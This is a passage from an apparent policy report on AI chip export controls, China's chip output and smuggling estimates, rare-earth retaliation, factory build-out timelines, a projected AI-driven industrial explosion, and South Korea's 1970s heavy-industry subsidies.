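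The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US-headquartered buyers. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The first effects came quickly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans for such projects. But a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from China. Congress is considering further bills on remote access and chipmaking tools.

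### China's chips and models

About 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the US share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker on average.

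A different count, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which probably explains much of the difference. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100s by then, about 3% of the world total and a third of China's total. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

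Trade statistics support the idea that smuggling is extensive. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That would be about a million H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including the rest of the server and cooling. Their estimate covers a later period, and their firm sells the data behind it, but it is within the same range.

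None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so they understate what Chinese developers have been able to use.

China's own production depends mainly on Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's newest chip does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100. Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power.

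Memory is Huawei's main constraint. Only about 240,000 of its 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use a slower kind, and the rest use foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled in. The stockpile will probably run out this year. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output in 2028 would be around 1% of Nvidia's.

Huawei can partly make up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its largest system on sale links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and it plans to link 8,192. It is uncertain how well that will work, because Huawei has not published figures on how fast data moves between distant chips. The largest sites still differ greatly in capacity. Epoch puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

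The gap between the leading Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap in hardware. In January 2026 Epoch estimated that China had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. As of December 2026, the best publicly released Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones. This comparison excludes any stronger models that companies haven't released.

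DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, became the standard example of how little the controls seemed to achieve. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million hours of chip time to train, which would cost about $5.6 million to rent. Allen, an analyst at a Washington think tank, told Congress that he saw some merit in the claim that controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI, but none in the claim that advanced AI doesn't need many chips. The $5.6 million covers only the final training run, not the hundreds of experiments before it. DeepSeek also used Nvidia's H800 chips, which China could buy legally until October 2023. It later tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, but could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

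Chinese developers have used smuggled and rented chips, and they can train their models on the answers of American ones, which takes far less computing power than starting from nothing. The small gap between Chinese and American models therefore doesn't prove that chips matter little. But after four years of export controls, the American lead is some months, much less than a 25-fold difference in chip output might suggest. Nobody knows how large the lead would have been without the controls.

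### Whether controls speed up Chinese production

Before the controls, Nvidia chips provided 90% of China's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia made 34% of the AI chips sold there. Its shipments fell 44% from a year earlier to 678,000, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, according to 凤凰网's *IDC：本土对手崛起 英伟达在华数据中心AI芯片份额降至34%* (2026), which cites the research firm IDC. Nine of the eleven Chinese makers that IDC tracks sold more than the year before.

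| Maker | Share of AI accelerators sold in China, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% |
| Huawei | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% |
| Cambricon | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% |
| Hygon | 3% |

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* instead reports that Nvidia's share has fallen to zero, based on a statement by Jensen Huang. IDC does not say which products make up its 34%, so the two figures may cover different products. Either way, Huawei's AI chip revenue is growing, from $7.5 billion in 2025 to an expected $12 billion this year.

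Huang argues that the controls gave Huawei a $50 billion market. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) links the controls to faster Chinese chip production, though it shows only a correlation. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, the shift to Chinese chips may be permanent, because developers who have written their software for them may not return to Nvidia even if the United States allows it.

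China's behaviour weakens this argument. Its government had made chip production a priority long before 2022, and when Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Beijing restricted them. So Nvidia probably wouldn't have kept its 90% share even without US controls, though China might have pushed its buyers less hard towards domestic chips if it had trusted the United States to keep selling.

The controls on tools and memory also keep Chinese chipmakers from expanding enough to meet demand. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), claims that Huawei would produce less than half of Nvidia's output even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. That fits Epoch's figures only if Huawei must rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory. CFR's warning about the H200 is easier to defend. Three million H200s would provide more than three times as much computing power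 as Huawei's entire output this year.

The invented example holds imports without the control at 100 a year, but Nvidia's output is growing quickly. Epoch estimates that it will reach nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028. If China could buy a tenth of that, it would get almost 10 million, compared with about 1 million from Huawei using Chinese high-bandwidth memory. In an optimistic scenario for China's memory makers, Huawei would reach 12 to 18 million in 2030. The controls therefore probably leave China with less computing power until about the end of the decade, even if they speed up its industry. The estimates for later years are too uncertain to support much of a conclusion.

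### What controls cost the exporter

The best evidence on costs comes from Crosignani and colleagues. They recorded when the United States added Chinese companies and institutions to its export-control lists, and used supply-chain records to find the American firms that had been selling to them. They then compared those suppliers with similar US exporters whose Chinese customers were not listed.

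Within 20 days of an announcement, the suppliers' share prices had fallen 2.5% relative to what the wider market would predict. That is $857 million for the average firm, and about $130 billion for all 156 of them. Other losses followed over the next three years:

- Revenue fell 8.6% and employment fell 6.6%.
- Operating profit fell by an amount equal to a quarter of its average.
- Banks lent the suppliers less and charged them more.
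- Investment in buildings and equipment did not change significantly.

The suppliers also stopped selling to many Chinese companies that were not on any list, probably because they feared future controls or worried that a customer might pass the goods on. The suppliers did not find replacement customers at home or in allied countries.

These losses may be a poor guide to the cost of withholding AI accelerators today, because the share-price data end in 2022, before the AI boom. When Nvidia can sell nearly everything it makes, it loses little by not selling to China, because other customers will buy the same chips. A sudden rule change can still be expensive, as in early 2025, when Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips and orders it could no longer use. Toolmakers have more trouble replacing Chinese sales, because much of the world's demand for their older machines comes from China.

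*Decoupling Risks* (2025), from ITIF, a US think tank that favours minimal chip controls, warns that lower sales could reduce research and so shrink the lead. This would be the most serious harm from the controls if it happened, because they are meant to protect that lead. Crosignani and colleagues found that investment held steady, but this is only partly reassuring because they did not measure research spending.

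Crosignani and colleagues found that Chinese companies on the US export control lists replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones and kept about as many suppliers as before. Firms from other countries that already sold to the listed companies saw their revenue rise, especially firms in countries allied with the United States. The supplier records show who trades with whom but not how good the products are, so a new Chinese supplier may be a poor replacement. Crosignani and colleagues also cite a patent study by Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), which found signs that US controls led Chinese firms to do more research of their own.

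Economic models differ on whether such costs can be justified. In *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade*, a government that cares only about its people's consumption has no reason to restrict technology exports, and the case for controls depends on national security. *Sabotage as Industrial Policy* (Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman, 2024) finds that broad limits on chip exports could make the controlling country better off even economically, because they stop a rival from learning the technology and becoming a competitor.

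### China's controls on rare earths

The rival can also retaliate with its own export controls. On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chipmakers and arms makers use these materials. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and the magnets that contain them. Two of the seven, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets keep their strength when a motor gets hot.

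China could withhold magnets without persuading any ally to join in, since it dominates magnet processing. Its magnet exports in May 2025 were 74% lower than a year earlier, and Ford had to close a factory in Chicago for a week. Tesla had to wait for magnets for its Optimus robot, and Elon Musk said that China wanted assurances that they would not be used in weapons. Exports recovered over the summer as officials issued more licences.

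The rules covered magnets but not motors that contain them. A robot company that bought complete actuators from China could therefore carry on, while one that made its own motors had to wait for a licence, which made it harder for companies to reduce their dependence on China.

Export restrictions also worked as a bargaining tool. In May 2025 the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted the restrictions in July as part of a deal that restarted China's magnet exports.

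In October 2025, ten days after the United States extended its export-control lists to subsidiaries of listed companies, China added five more elements to its own export controls. It also claimed authority over goods made in other countries if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, so $50 worth would have been enough to cover a $50,000 humanoid robot. Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of the month, and each country suspended its new rule for a year.

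China's suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026, nine days before the US rule on remote access took effect. Unless the two governments have extended it, the October rules are back in force. The suspension did not cover the licence requirement of April 2025, which had no end date, although China agreed to issue broader licences for American users. Either way, a robot maker outside China should plan for another interruption, because new magnet plants take years to build.

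Further retaliation could also affect chipmaking, because China's share of the rare earths needed to make chips is about 90%, according to Ruberry (2026) in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*. But China has more to lose from a general breakdown in the chip trade. Epoch estimates that its economy is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the American economy. The risk of economic damage may discourage both governments from ending the trade completely, but it did not prevent the shortages of 2025.

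### Extending controls to robot parts

The United States could also withhold parts that Chinese robots need. The obvious candidate is Nvidia's Jetson module, the small computer inside many Chinese humanoids. Nvidia is American, so the United States could cut off Jetson sales without an ally's help. Chinese robot companies would then have to redo much of their software. The argument for acting soon is that they will depend on Jetson less as Chinese alternatives improve.

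A ban on selling robot computer modules to China would be very hard to enforce. Smugglers would need only 12,800 modules to supply every humanoid that China made in 2025, and each module costs about $3,000 and fits in one hand. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of accelerators, in servers that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, and even those are smuggled into China. A robot's computer also needs far less performance than a data-centre chip, so Chinese chipmakers could probably match it sooner. A narrower ban on sales to companies that build robots for the Chinese armed forces would cost Nvidia little, but smuggling would weaken that too.

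Most mechanical parts are worse candidates for a ban, because China already makes so many of them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a rival makes 80 gearboxes a year and imports 20, and that a complete ban raises its output growth from 20% to 50% a year. In the first year its supply falls from 100 to 80. A year later it has 120, compared with 116 without the ban. Even if growth rises only to 30%, its supply reaches the level it would have had without the ban in two years.

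China still gets most of its best high-precision screws from German and Japanese companies. To cut off that supply, both governments would have to agree to give up a large market and risk losing Chinese magnets in retaliation. American humanoid makers would also be at risk, because China could withhold the actuators and other parts that keep their costs down.

Machines that make precision parts are the best candidates for export controls. As with chipmaking tools, withholding them limits how fast the rival can expand its own production, and Chinese toolmakers are still weak at the top of the market. Many countries already require export licences for the most accurate machines because of their military uses. Germany and Japan could apply those rules more strictly to grinding machines for screws and gears, but they would have to act together, since either could supply what the other withheld.

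## Estimating how long a build-out takes

A build-out starts with the decision to fund production and ends when the new factories produce at competitive cost and quality. A tariff or an export control can take effect within weeks, but a new chip factory or magnet plant usually takes years. A government that wants to protect its industry until new factories are ready needs a realistic estimate of when that will be.

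### The stages and the critical path

Public money is often slow to arrive. Congress passed the CHIPS Act, the main US law on chip subsidies, in August 2022, but the government didn't sign its final award to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, until November 2024. A manufacturer also needs permits and a site with enough power and water. Builders then put up the factory while other companies make the machines for it. Engineers install the machines and run trial production. Customers test the results, a step known as qualification, before they order in volume. Finally, the factory has to raise its yield (the share of its output that works) and lower its costs.

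Some of these stages can overlap. A company can order machines before its building has a roof, but nobody can test a gearbox that doesn't exist yet. Planners calculate the earliest end of each stage as follows:

end of a stage = its own length + the latest end among the stages it depends on

The longest chain of dependent stages, called the critical path, determines when the whole project finishes. Suppose a hypothetical factory building takes 18 months, and its machines, ordered when construction starts, take 24 months to arrive and another 6 to install. The line is ready in month 30, even if the building is finished in 12 months. Getting the machines 6 months sooner would save 6 months, but saving more than that would also require finishing the building sooner.

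A product that needs several new parts will probably be later than the forecast for any one of them. If each of five parts has an 80% chance of being ready within three years, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that all five are ready by then is 0.8⁵, or 33%. That chance is somewhat higher if the delays share a cause, such as a shortage of electricians.

### TSMC in Arizona and Kumamoto

TSMC built its first factories in Arizona and in Kumamoto, Japan, at nearly the same time:

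| | Arizona, first factory | Kumamoto, first factory |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | May 2020 | November 2021 |
| Start of construction | April 2021 | April 2022 |
| Volume production | Late 2024 | December 2024 |
| Time from announcement | About 4½ years | About 3 years |
| Time from start of construction | About 3½ years | 2 years 8 months |
| Technology | 4 nanometres | 12 to 28 nanometres |

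The comparison is a little unfair to Arizona, whose chips are far more advanced than Kumamoto's, which go into cars, phones and industrial equipment. The Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Begins Semiconductor Mass Production at Kumamoto Plant in Japan* reports that the Kumamoto factory opened in February 2024 and spent most of that year on trial production. Even with an established technology, it took ten months after opening to reach mass production.

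Most of Arizona's four and a half years was also planned. TSMC's original announcement (2020) scheduled construction to start in 2021 and production in 2024. The first machines arrived in December 2022. In July 2023 the company postponed production to 2025 because it lacked skilled workers to install the equipment, but production began in late 2024. Yields are now comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona* gives nearly five years from groundbreaking, compared with about two in Taiwan, but the five-year figure is closer to the time since the announcement.

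TSMC began building its factories in Japan and Arizona before their subsidies were final. Japan approved its support in June 2022, two months after construction began, and the final US award came when the Arizona factory was about to start volume production. TSMC could afford to go ahead with its own money, but a small gearbox maker probably couldn't, so a slow grant would delay the smaller company much more.

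The second factories make it less clear that Japan is simply faster. TSMC planned to start production at its second Arizona factory in 2026 (TSMC, 2022), then delayed the start to 2027 or 2028. The structure was complete in 2025, and workers are now installing equipment. In its October 2026 earnings call, TSMC brought the start of volume production forward to the third quarter of 2027.

Toyota, one of the investors in the second Kumamoto factory, announced that construction would begin by the end of 2024 and operation by the end of 2027. Construction began only in October 2025, according to *TSMC begins construction of Kumamoto second fab* (TechNode, 2025). TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had blamed the delay on traffic congestion around the site. The company then replaced the planned 6-nanometre technology with 3-nanometre technology to meet demand for AI chips. It now expects to install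 equipment and start production in 2028, according to *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab* (Tseng and Shih, 2026). The second Arizona factory should therefore open first. These dates depend as much on what TSMC wants to make, and how urgently, as on the country.

TSMC's later Arizona factories are further off. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that equipment will start arriving at the third in September 2027, and TSMC plans volume production there by the end of the decade. The company broke ground on the fifth on 4 December 2026 but gave no production date, according to *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026).

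Making an AI accelerator also requires a packaging plant, which connects the processor to its memory in a single package. TSMC started early work on its first such plant in Arizona only in 2026. Until a plant like this opens, most accelerator processors made in Arizona will still have to be sent to Asia for packaging.

### Magnets, robots and data centres

MP Materials has the closest thing to a complete American magnet supply chain. It restarted the Mountain Pass rare-earth mine in California around the end of 2017, but for years it sent the concentrated ore to China for processing. It began producing separated rare earths for magnets in 2023. It announced a magnet factory in Texas in December 2021, broke ground in April 2022, and started trial production of car magnets there in January 2025. The factory therefore took about three years to reach trial production, and the whole chain took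 about seven, even though the mine already existed. A new mine commonly takes more than a decade.

The dysprosium and terbium for heat-resistant magnets require a separate processing line. The Defense Department awarded MP Materials $35 million for one in February 2022. In 2025 the company expected to start it up in mid-2026, more than four years after the award. Magnet factories can be quicker to build. The Canadian company Neo Performance Materials began building one in Estonia in mid-2023 and opened it in September 2025.

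Opening a robot factory is much easier than reaching full production. In September 2023, Agility Robotics announced RoboFab, an Oregon factory meant to make 10,000 humanoid robots a year, and expected to open it within months. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the factory currently makes 150 to 500 a year. The main reason is probably a shortage of customers.

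Speed reducers are a tighter limit than factory space. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's current output could supply at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers bought all of it. They expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and to grow much more if demand surges. Reducer plants work to micrometre tolerances but don't need the clean rooms that chipmaking does, so they should be quicker to build than chip factories.

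AI data centres can be built faster still. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI moved into a disused appliance factory in Memphis and had 100,000 Nvidia chips running after 122 days. The grid could not yet supply enough power, so xAI used gas turbines on the site. The developer Crusoe started building a data centre on open land in Abilene, Texas, in June 2024, and the first buildings were running by September 2025. Data centres buy finished chips and have no manufacturing yields to improve, so the power supply usually determines how long they take to build. In 2025 large power transformers could take two years or more to arrive.

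### Why some countries build faster

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) compares chip factories built from 1990 to 2020. The average time from the start of construction to production was 584 days in Japan, 654 in Taiwan and 736 in the United States. The US average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. Newer factories are more complex, but Asian countries were building those too.

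Permits explain part of the difference. VerWey reports that a US chip factory may need 12 to 18 months to get an air-quality permit before construction can start. Until Congress exempted many chip projects in October 2024, federal subsidies could also trigger an environmental review. Wei said in January 2025 that every step in Arizona needed a permit and that the work took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. TSMC also had to spend $35 million helping to write about 18,000 rules where none existed for a plant like this.

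Experience also affects how long construction takes. Taiwan has crews that move from one chip factory to the next, and their suppliers are nearby. Arizona should gain some of this advantage as TSMC keeps building there, if the work is steady enough to keep the crews together.

For ordinary assembly plants, the gap between countries is wider. Denain and Rivière estimate that construction takes 10 to 12 months in China, or 6 to 9 at best, and more than two years in most Western countries. But a Western company can often convert an old car plant in 6 to 10 months. Ford's Louisville plant, for example, switched to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. A government that needs capacity quickly should therefore look for empty factories to convert before it pays for new ones.

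### Wartime aircraft and Tesla's Shanghai factory

US factories made about 6,000 aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, but a single plant could still take years to reach its target output. Ford broke ground on Willow Run, a huge bomber factory in Michigan, in spring 1941, completed its first bombers in autumn 1942, and reached its target of one an hour only in 1944. Denain and Rivière add that synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into a full industry, even with wartime urgency and enormous government funding.

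Economists have long used these factories as evidence that producers improve with experience, but Ilzetzki (2023) points out that most of the evidence only shows productivity and output rising together. The military may have ordered more from plants that were already improving. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2024) therefore uses changes in which aircraft the war required. If commanders needed more long-range bombers, for example, the plants that made them got more orders for reasons unrelated to their efficiency.

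Larger orders made plants more productive, mostly those already close to full capacity. These plants improved their production methods, outsourced more work and reduced absenteeism. In Ilzetzki's 2021 draft, 1% more demand raised productivity by 0.2%, so doubling demand would raise it by about 15%. Plants with spare capacity mainly used more of it. Likewise, a large government order for humanoids would probably raise RoboFab's output quickly, but the company would have little reason to find better methods until the factory was nearly full.

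The wartime build-out had advantages that a robot programme now lacks. The government paid for many of the plants and promised to buy what they made. In February 1942 it stopped civilian car production, which freed whole factories and their workers. The country still had many unemployed people in 1940, and it made most of its own machine tools. Today a US gearbox plant would have to compete for engineers with chip factories and data centres, and it might have to order its grinding machines from abroad. The easiest advantage to restore is probably guaranteed orders, which the government could still offer without a war.

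Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking in January 2019 to trial production in eight months. That excludes the preparation after Tesla signed its agreement with the city in July 2018. Customers outside the company received their first cars in January 2020, so the full process took about 18 months, which is still fast.

Shanghai provided land and quick permits, and Chinese banks lent most of the money. Tesla was also copying a car it already made in California, and only about 30% of the parts were Chinese at first, so it could start before its local suppliers were ready. An American humanoid maker could also start early by using foreign parts, but a company that has to avoid Chinese parts from the beginning must wait for the slowest new supplier.

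### A robot joint without Chinese parts

Suppose the United States decides to fund production of a million robot joints a year, enough for about 40,000 humanoids with 25 joints each. All of the parts must come from the United States or its allies, including magnets made from newly processed ore. The ranges below are invented, but they are roughly in line with the real projects:

| Part | Longest chain of stages, in months | First parts ready |
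|---|---|---|
| Motor windings and housings | Grant 6–12, new line in an existing factory 6–10 | Month 12–22 |
| Sensors | Grant 6–12, calibration equipment 9–15 | Month 15–27 |
| Speed reducers | Grant 6–12, delivery of grinding machines 12–18, trial production 6–9 | Month 24–39 |
| Magnets | Grant 6–12, permits 6–12, processing plant 18–30, start-up 6–12 | Month 36–66 |

Once all the parts are available, robot makers test the complete joint for 6 to 12 months, and the joint factory needs another 12 to 24 months to reach competitive yields and costs. The total is 54 to 102 months, or four and a half to eight and a half years. The magnets are the last part to be ready, and their longest stage is building the plant that separates the rare earths. Faster delivery of grinding machines would therefore not shorten the total.

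The government could save much of this time by allowing Chinese magnets at first. The joint factory could then open when the reducers are ready and reach competitive costs in month 42 to 75. The new magnets would arrive during that time, and testing them in the joint would take 6 to 12 months. A competitive joint without Chinese parts would be ready in month 42 to 78, one to two years sooner than if Chinese parts were excluded from the first day.

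A small programme might not need a new processing plant. Analysts usually estimate that a humanoid contains 2 to 4 kilograms of rare-earth magnets, so making 40,000 a year would take at most 160 tonnes of magnets. MP Materials designed its Texas factory to start at about 1,000 tonnes a year, though carmakers and other customers want those magnets too. The Australian company Lynas began separating dysprosium and terbium in Malaysia in 2025. If robot makers could get enough from these two companies, the supply of speed reducers would determine how long the build-out takes. Making millions of humanoids would require new processing plants.

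### Whether AI and robots will shorten build-outs

AI could make these estimates obsolete. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the term "industrial explosion" for very rapid growth driven by machines that build more machines. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers, for instance by telling an inexperienced electrician how to wire a machine. In the second, robots and automated factories reproduce themselves without human labour. In the third, machines assemble products atom by atom. The paper considers the possibility of the physical economy eventually doubling every week.

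*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most detailed calculation for the middle phase. It assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work, but no other new technology. The calculation starts from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with the equipment and buildings each one uses. A factory today can expand only as far as it can hire workers. If robots do the work, the economy can produce its own workers and use its output to build more capacity.

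For an economy with a single product, the maximum growth rate would be

growth rate = (1 − a) / b − d

where a is the share of output used up as materials and energy, b is the equipment and buildings needed for each unit of yearly output, and d is the share of these that wears out each year. If a is 0.4, b is 0.7 and d is 0.1 (invented values), output grows at a continuous rate of 76% a year and doubles in 11 months. Binder's full calculation gives a doubling time of about a year. If people consumed half of the output, it would be 20 months.

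The formula assumes that new factories are ready at once. If each one takes a year to build and its owner pays the full cost at the start, the doubling time in this example rises from 11 months to 19, or to 30 if building takes three years. Binder also includes construction delays and still gets a doubling time of well under two years. Slow construction therefore makes an industrial explosion much slower but doesn't prevent one.

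Physical limits are the main reason for doubt. Denain and Rivière consider what would happen if demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, with ordinary human engineers and managers still in charge. They think the world could certainly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would take unusual luck, mostly because of speed reducers. They leave out robots that help build robots, which would become important only after companies had deployed many of them.

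Binder accepts that the start would be slow. Total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that used solar panels, batteries and nuclear power instead of fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. Binder sees other minerals as a minor problem because mining is only about 1% of output, so even much higher costs would do little harm.

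That reply works better for the long run than for the first few years. Because mining is a small share of output, the economy could afford expensive minerals, but that doesn't show how quickly a new mine or processing plant could open. A shortage of magnets, a tiny part of a car's cost, closed Ford's Chicago factory in 2025.

Another objection is that robots may not be able to do everything. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, since everyone else could move to the remaining task. This assumes they can learn it quickly. An accountant could not learn to install chipmaking equipment within a month, though AI instructions of the kind Forethought describes would make the change easier. Local opposition and regulation could also slow construction, but Binder expects that investment would move to places that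 allow it.

For a build-out that starts now, AI is likely to speed up some stages sooner than others. It can already prepare permit applications, design production lines and search for the causes of faults. It does less to shorten the construction of a processing plant or the months of wear testing that a gearbox needs. If AI halved every stage in the robot-joint example except the construction of the processing plant, the fastest case would fall from 54 months to 36, a large improvement but far from the pace of an industrial explosion. If robots learned to do construction work during those years, that construction would take less time too, so a government should be careful about promising subsidies on the assumption that build times in 2030 will match today's.

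### How a lead in robots could compound

If robots help make robots, a country that starts earlier has more of them to build its next factories. Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. This ratio stays at four if both countries keep doubling every year, but the difference in the number of robots also doubles each year.

The ratio of the leader's output to the follower's grows only if the leader expands faster. If the leader's output doubles every 12 months and the follower's every 18, a ratio of 4 grows to 16 in six years. The leader might expand faster because it has more experience, can outbid the follower for scarce parts, or reinvests more of its output. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could have an advantage in industrial expansion, and even win the industrial race after losing the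 race to advanced AI. A government that can hold down consumption and override local objections could build more factories sooner.

So far, robots have done little to speed up the production of more robots. Robot arms have helped to make other robots for decades, but people still do much of the work. Parts account for most of a humanoid's cost, so cheaper assembly alone would not set off rapid growth. The effect would become strong if robots could also make gearboxes, run processing plants and put up buildings. China's lead in installing factory robots and making humanoids would then be a large advantage.

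A follower can reduce that advantage by building its own factories with robots bought from the leader, as China did with Japanese and European robot arms. An import ban rules this out. That matters little while humanoids do little useful work, but it would matter much more once they could help build a factory.

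## What past subsidy programmes achieved

A subsidy programme should raise an industry's output above what it would have been without the money, and the gain should be worth the cost. Most studies measure only whether output changed. Juhász and colleagues point out that a programme could be effective but wasteful, for example if a government expanded its steel industry when the market failure was in pharmaceuticals.

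A subsidy's effect on output is hard to measure because governments don't choose industries at random. Subsidies look more effective than they are if they go to industries that were about to grow anyway, and less effective if they go to struggling ones. The more convincing studies therefore use a comparison group to estimate what would have happened without the support.

### South Korea's heavy industry drive, 1973–79

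In 1969 President Richard Nixon declared that the United States would stop giving its Asian allies direct military support. South Korea had no arms industry and faced a well-armed North Korea. In January 1973 President Park Chung-hee announced a drive to build up steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. The drive ended abruptly after the head of Park's intelligence service assassinated him in October 1979.

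Korea relied mainly on subsidised loans, which made up half of all domestic credit and carried interest rates that averaged 5 percentage points below the benchmark. Targeted firms also got tax breaks and could import most of their inputs without paying the full tariff. Protection for their own products rose little, so Korea mostly avoided making machinery and materials more expensive for the factories that used them.

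In *Manufacturing Revolutions*, Lane (2025) compares the growth of targeted industries with that of the rest of Korean manufacturing. Lane's preferred estimate is that targeting raised output 128% above what it would have been if the targeted industries had grown at the same rate as the rest. The estimate is about 77% with broader industry categories, for which the data start earlier.

Output per worker in the targeted industries rose 17% more than in other industries, and prices ended up about 10% lower relative to those in other industries. The gap in output remained in 1986, when the data end, and the targeted industries' exports kept gaining after the support stopped. Industries that bought heavily from the targeted ones also grew faster, though their prices had begun to fall relative to others' before 1973. Suppliers to the targeted industries saw no clear benefit.

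The main doubt about these results is that the targeted industries might have taken off anyway, because planners chose ones in which Japan had already succeeded and which seemed within Korea's reach. But targeted and untargeted industries had grown at similar rates from 1967 to 1972, and foreign lenders did not expect a take-off. In 1969 the World Bank blocked a steel mill because it saw no comparative advantage in Korean steel. Lane also finds that the same industries did not pull ahead as much in other countries. Selection may explain part of the result, but probably not most of it.

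#### Whether the drive was worth its cost

Lane does not estimate the cost, but Choi and Levchenko (2021) do in *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy*, using loan contracts from Korea's national archives. The government guaranteed foreign loans for chosen firms, which paid about 9% interest when US inflation was 8%. Unofficial lenders in Korea charged 30 to 40% when Korean inflation was 14.5%.

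In South Korea, a firm that received twice as much subsidised credit as another grew 8.3 percentage points more in total between 1982 and 2009, after the subsidies had ended. That is only 0.3 points a year. Choi and Levchenko's economic model estimates that Koreans would have been 3 to 4% worse off without the subsidy programme, even after subtracting the sales that subsidised firms took from others. Most of the gain in the model comes from learning by doing. An earlier draft put the gain at 22 to 31%, according to NBER's *South Korea's Industrial Policy* (2021), so the estimated benefit depends heavily on the model.

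Kim, Lee and Shin's *The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy* (2021) is less favourable. It measures total factor productivity, which compares output with all the labour and equipment used to produce it. The average plant in the targeted industries and regions improved faster than plants elsewhere, but the targeted industries as a whole did not, because much of the production went to the wrong plants.

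In an invented example, one plant makes 10 units of output per unit of input, another makes 5, and each uses half the inputs, so the average is 7.5. Both plants then improve by 20%, to 12 and 6, but cheap credit lets the less productive plant expand until it uses three-quarters of the inputs. The average is still 7.5 (0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 6).

In the targeted industries and regions, the top tenth of plants produced 65% of value added in 1968 and 93% in 1978, but they were not necessarily the most productive. This mismatch between size and productivity was worst among plants that opened during the drive. Kim and colleagues calculate that productivity would have been 40% higher in 1980 if the mismatch had not worsened. They have no data on equipment for 1969 to 1977, so they cannot follow productivity through most of the drive.

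According to VoxDev, a website on which economists summarise research, most of the special treatment of large firms had disappeared by the 1990s. Yet the top three firms, which were 2.3 times as productive as others in their sector in 1972, were 8.8 times as productive in 2011. Continuing subsidies therefore can't explain why these firms stayed large, but early subsidies may have helped them become productive, as Choi and Levchenko argue.

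Korea's drive clearly raised output and probably repaid its cost, though it would have achieved much more if the credit had gone to better plants. It also helped firms that could hardly borrow at reasonable rates. American robot makers have this problem to a lesser degree, because investors have been eager to fund humanoids. A small gearbox maker that banks consider too risky is closer to the position of the Korean firms.

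### China's shipbuilding programme, 2006–13

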